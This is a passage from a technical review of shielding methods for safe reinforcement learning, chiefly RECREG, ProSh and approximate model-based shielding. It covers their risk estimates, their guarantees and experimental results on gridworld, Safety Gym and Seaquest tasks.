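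The simulations have to be short because prediction errors accumulate. DreamerV2 typically simulates 15 steps when it trains its policy. Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate the disadvantage of short simulations with a robot in a grid where a conveyor belt leads to acid. If the robot simulates only two steps ahead, it doesn't detect the danger until it is on the belt and can't get off. They therefore add a critic that estimates the cost after the last simulated step. The critic can learn that the belt is dangerous, so the simulation doesn't have to reach the acid. They use two critics with delayed copies to avoid overestimating the cost, whereas Bharadhwaj and colleagues deliberately raise their critic's estimates.

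Goodall and Belardinelli also calculate how many simulated futures the risk estimate needs. To keep the sampling error below $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to simulate

$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

futures. An error of 0.01 with 99% confidence takes about 26,500. This calculation assumes that the world model is correct, and they leave the case of a learned model to future work. If the network has never seen a certain kind of accident, a million simulations may not contain one either.

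The deep version of RECREG, which uses DreamerV3, differs from the 2023 method mainly in the policy it simulates. The 2023 method simulates the task policy, so it estimates policy risk. RECREG simulates the proposed action and then the backup policy, which brings the estimate closer to minimum risk. If the task policy tends to cross the Ledge, the 2023 method may block "approach", while RECREG may allow it because the backup policy would retreat.

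RECREG's deep version uses 512 simulations per decision and a threshold of 0.01. With 512 samples, the formula above guarantees an error below 0.07 with 99% confidence, but it is pessimistic for small risks. An action with a 2% risk in the world model would pass the test about 6% of the time, by exact calculation. Errors in the world model are probably a larger problem than this sampling error.

This version can optionally use a critic at the end of the simulation. If it does, a future also counts as unsafe when the critic's estimate at the last step exceeds $c\,\gamma^H$, where $c$ is the cost of a violation. With Goodall and Belardinelli's settings of $c = 10$, $\gamma = 0.997$ and $H = 30$, this cutoff is 9.1. The critic therefore mainly detects failures that are almost certain, since a 50% chance of a single violation on the next step gives an estimate of only about 5.

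The threshold also stays at 0.01 for every step. A game of Seaquest can last 27,000 steps, so the thresholds add up to 270, and RECREG's limit on the risk of a whole run doesn't apply.

### Known rules around a learned critic

In small environments, RECREG can also run without any model of the transition probabilities. This model-free mode learns a separate table of risks for each number of remaining steps:

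$$Q_h(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big\{I(s'),\ Q_{h-1}(s', a_b)\big\}\Big], \qquad Q_0 = 0$$

Here $I(s')$ is 1 if the next state is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and $a_b$ is the backup policy's action in $s'$. The shield compares $Q_H$ with the threshold for the current step. Because the equation has no discount factor, the estimates converge to real probabilities of a violation within $H$ steps.

The backup policy learns from costs that are discounted only after a violation. An action's value under this policy is therefore the probability of a violation divided by $1-\gamma$, however far away the violation is. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation probability of 0.02 gives a value of 2. In other critics, discounting distorts the value by giving distant violations less weight.

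However, the backup policy's table starts at zero in the convergence proof. If the risk tables do too, the shield initially accepts every action.

RECREG does use exact knowledge of the safety rule. In one version of its ColourBombV2 gridworld, an agent that steps on a bomb must reach a tile of another type within 10 steps and stay there for two. Whether the agent is safe depends on what it did earlier, so RECREG tracks this history with an automaton, which has a fixed set of states and known rules for moving between them. The automaton for this rule has 22 states, and combining them with the gridworld's 225 states gives 4,950 states in which the critic has to estimate risk.

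Learning all of these separately would take a lot of experience, but the automaton's rules are known. When the agent moves from one tile to the next, the program can calculate what would have happened from each of the 22 automaton states, so a single move gives 22 training records. Goodall and Belardinelli found that the model-free mode learned more slowly on ColourBombV2 without these extra records and had a low probability of safety.

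### What remains guaranteed

The table compares the guarantees of the combined methods. RECREG's limit on a run is subject to the gap in its proof described earlier.

| Method | Learned part | First day of training | After convergence | If the learned part is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVEL | Task policy; later shields, each with a proof | No violations, if the worst-case model and first shield are correct | Same as on the first day | Lower reward, same safety |
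| Verification-guided shielding | Task policy | Nothing from the network; the shield must check every action | No violations, if the shield is correct and the network stays unchanged | The shield stays on wherever the proof fails |
| ProSh | Critic and both policies | Expected cost within a bound that is usually too high to be useful | Expected cost close to the budget, if the critic's largest error approaches zero | The bound rises by 400 times the critic's largest error at $\gamma_c = 0.995$ |
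| Approximate model-based shielding | World model, critics and both policies | None | A limit on sampling error, if the world model is exact | None |
| RECREG, model-based | Transition probabilities and both policies | None until the agent has tried every action often enough | The risk limit for a run, with a stated confidence | The shield may accept actions above the limit |
| RECREG, model-free | Risk tables and both policies | None | The risk limit for a run, if $H$ is long enough | The shield may accept actions above the limit |

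Only REVEL has a useful guarantee of its own from the first action, and it requires the most from the developer. For the methods that learn risk, safety early in training has to be tested by experiment.

### Tests in small environments

Goodall and Belardinelli compared the two learning modes of RECREG with other methods on nine small tasks, repeating each experiment 10 times. Each cell in the table below gives the average return and then the probability of completing a run without a violation. Penalised Q-learning subtracts a fixed penalty for violations, and TRPO-Lag is a Lagrangian method that also limits how much the policy changes in each update.

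| Task | Target safety | RECREG, model-free | RECREG, model-based | Penalised Q-learning | TRPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MediaStreaming | 0.96 | −21.7 / 0.961 | −22.9 / 0.985 | −22.3 / 0.975 | −24.1 / 0.986 |
| BridgeCrossing | 0.95 | 0.998 / 0.998 | 0.997 / 0.998 | 0.998 / 0.998 | 0.000 / 0.939 |
| BridgeCrossingV2 | 0.99 | 0.665 / 0.995 | 0.681 / 0.985 | 0.414 / 0.985 | 0.495 / 0.994 |
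| ColourBomb, rule 1 | 0.95 | 0.911 / 0.996 | 0.706 / 0.980 | 1.000 / 0.998 | 1.000 / 0.974 |
| ColourBomb, rule 2 | 0.95 | 0.935 / 0.996 | 0.885 / 0.993 | 0.996 / 0.996 | 1.000 / 0.961 |
| ColourBombV2, rule 1 | 0.99 or 0.975 | 21.4 / 0.980 | 18.5 / 0.986 | 20.5 / 0.877 | 21.3 / 0.975 |
| ColourBombV2, rule 2 | 0.99 or 0.975 | 22.0 / 0.978 | 24.9 / 0.967 | 22.7 / 0.949 | 23.3 / 0.853 |
| ColourBombV2, rule 3 | 0.99 or 0.975 | 26.5 / 0.979 | 23.2 / 0.996 | 22.4 / 0.947 | 21.3 / 0.979 |
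| MiniPacman | 0.99 | 0.912 / 0.894 | 0.063 / 0.984 | 0.925 / 0.883 | 0.981 / 0.894 |

The paper gives two safety targets for ColourBombV2, 0.99 with the results and 0.975 in the task description. With a target of 0.99, each RECREG mode meets the target in five of the nine tasks, while TRPO-Lag and penalised Q-learning each meet it in four. With 0.975, the model-free RECREG mode meets it in eight, the model-based mode and TRPO-Lag in six each, and penalised Q-learning in four. The experiments probably used the lower target, since the cost limit for the constrained methods was 0.025.

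RECREG's advantage is clearest in ColourBombV2 with rule 3, where its model-free mode had the highest return of the four methods and was about as safe as TRPO-Lag. In BridgeCrossing, neither TRPO-Lag nor constrained policy optimization ever reached the goal. But in the two smaller ColourBomb tasks, penalised Q-learning was at least as safe as both RECREG modes and had higher returns.

In MiniPacman, which has by far the most states, RECREG performed worse without the exact transition probabilities. It scored above 0.99 on both measures when it had them. The model-free mode kept most of the return but met the ghost in about one run in ten. The model-based mode was much safer but hardly ever collected the food.

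The safety figures are averages over the last 100 training episodes, so they don't include violations from early training, when the learned shields were least reliable. Goodall and Belardinelli chose a separate horizon for each task, from 2 to 20 steps. They suggest increasing the horizon until the agent is safe enough, but testing this on a real robot may cause violations. The Q-learning penalty was 100 for MediaStreaming and 10 for the other tasks.

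The comparison with Recovery RL, which met the safety targets less reliably, is less fair. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that Recovery RL is also too cautious, because its critic estimates the combined risk of the task and backup policies. But in most tasks, its threshold was the total allowed risk divided equally among the steps, whereas RECREG carries unused risk forward. In BridgeCrossing, for example, Recovery RL's threshold was 0.05 divided by 400 steps, or 0.000125. The thresholds may therefore explain some of the difference in return.

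### Tests with continuous control and images

*ProSh* reports tests on six simulated control tasks, with three runs per method. In two tasks, where a robot has to move fast without exceeding a speed limit, ProSh kept its average cost below the cost limit throughout training. In two others, where a vehicle has to circle inside a boundary, it stayed below the cost limit after a short initial phase. PPO-Saute, which adds the remaining cost budget to the state, was the only other method that stayed safe in both circling tasks, but it earned less reward than ProSh.

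The hardest tasks were the two where the vehicle has to reach a goal and avoid hazards. ProSh's average cost stayed below the limit of 5, but some runs probably exceeded it, since the limit lay within one standard deviation of the average. ProSh earned less reward than constrained policy optimization, which violated the limit. PPO-Saute was safe but earned almost no reward, although on one of the speed tasks it was safe and earned the most.

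These results are better than one would expect from the theorem, but the comparison gave ProSh an advantage. Its learning rates varied between tasks, by up to a factor of 100 for the policies, while the other methods used a software library's default settings. Three runs are also too few to measure rare failures.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the deep version of RECREG on camera images from Seaquest and from three navigation tasks in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. They averaged the results over five training runs. Each cell in the next table gives the return and then the number of violations per 10,000 steps. The augmented Lagrangian is a constrained method built on the same world model.

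| Task | DreamerV3 without safety | Augmented Lagrangian | Approximate model-based shielding | RECREG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, full rule | 2,440 / 5.3 | 706 / 9.8 | 2,350 / 4.2 | 3,140 / 4.4 |
| Seaquest, 30-step rule | 2,440 / 17.9 | 580 / 1.9 | 2,480 / 2.0 | 2,700 / 2.5 |
| PointGoal1 | 22.2 / 562 | 19.1 / 111 | 16.7 / 38 | 17.3 / 50 |
| PointGoal2 | 20.6 / 1,880 | 12.7 / 337 | 6.4 / 126 | 7.9 / 213 |
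| CarGoal1 | 17.4 / 836 | 11.2 / 444 | 7.3 / 55 | 7.6 / 37 |

On Seaquest with the full rule, which covers oxygen, enemies and surfacing without a diver, RECREG had only 16% fewer violations than an agent with no safety mechanism. At that rate, RECREG would still have about 12 violations in a full-length game. Goodall and Belardinelli explain that the full rule closely matches good play, so an ordinary agent learns to follow it anyway. With the 30-step rule, which good play doesn't require, RECREG reduced violations by 86%.

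In the navigation tasks, RECREG reduced violations by a factor of 9 to 23. It kept 78% of the return of the agent without safety measures in PointGoal1, but only about 40% in the other two tasks. It still had several violations per 1,000-step run in all three tasks, so an application where one collision is unacceptable would need a stronger method.

RECREG had higher returns than approximate model-based shielding in all five comparisons but more violations in four. The differences in return are small compared with the variation between runs. On Seaquest with the full rule, the returns differed by 790, with standard errors of 326 and 340, and in the other tasks the returns were even closer. Training with either method took about twice as long as with unmodified DreamerV3.
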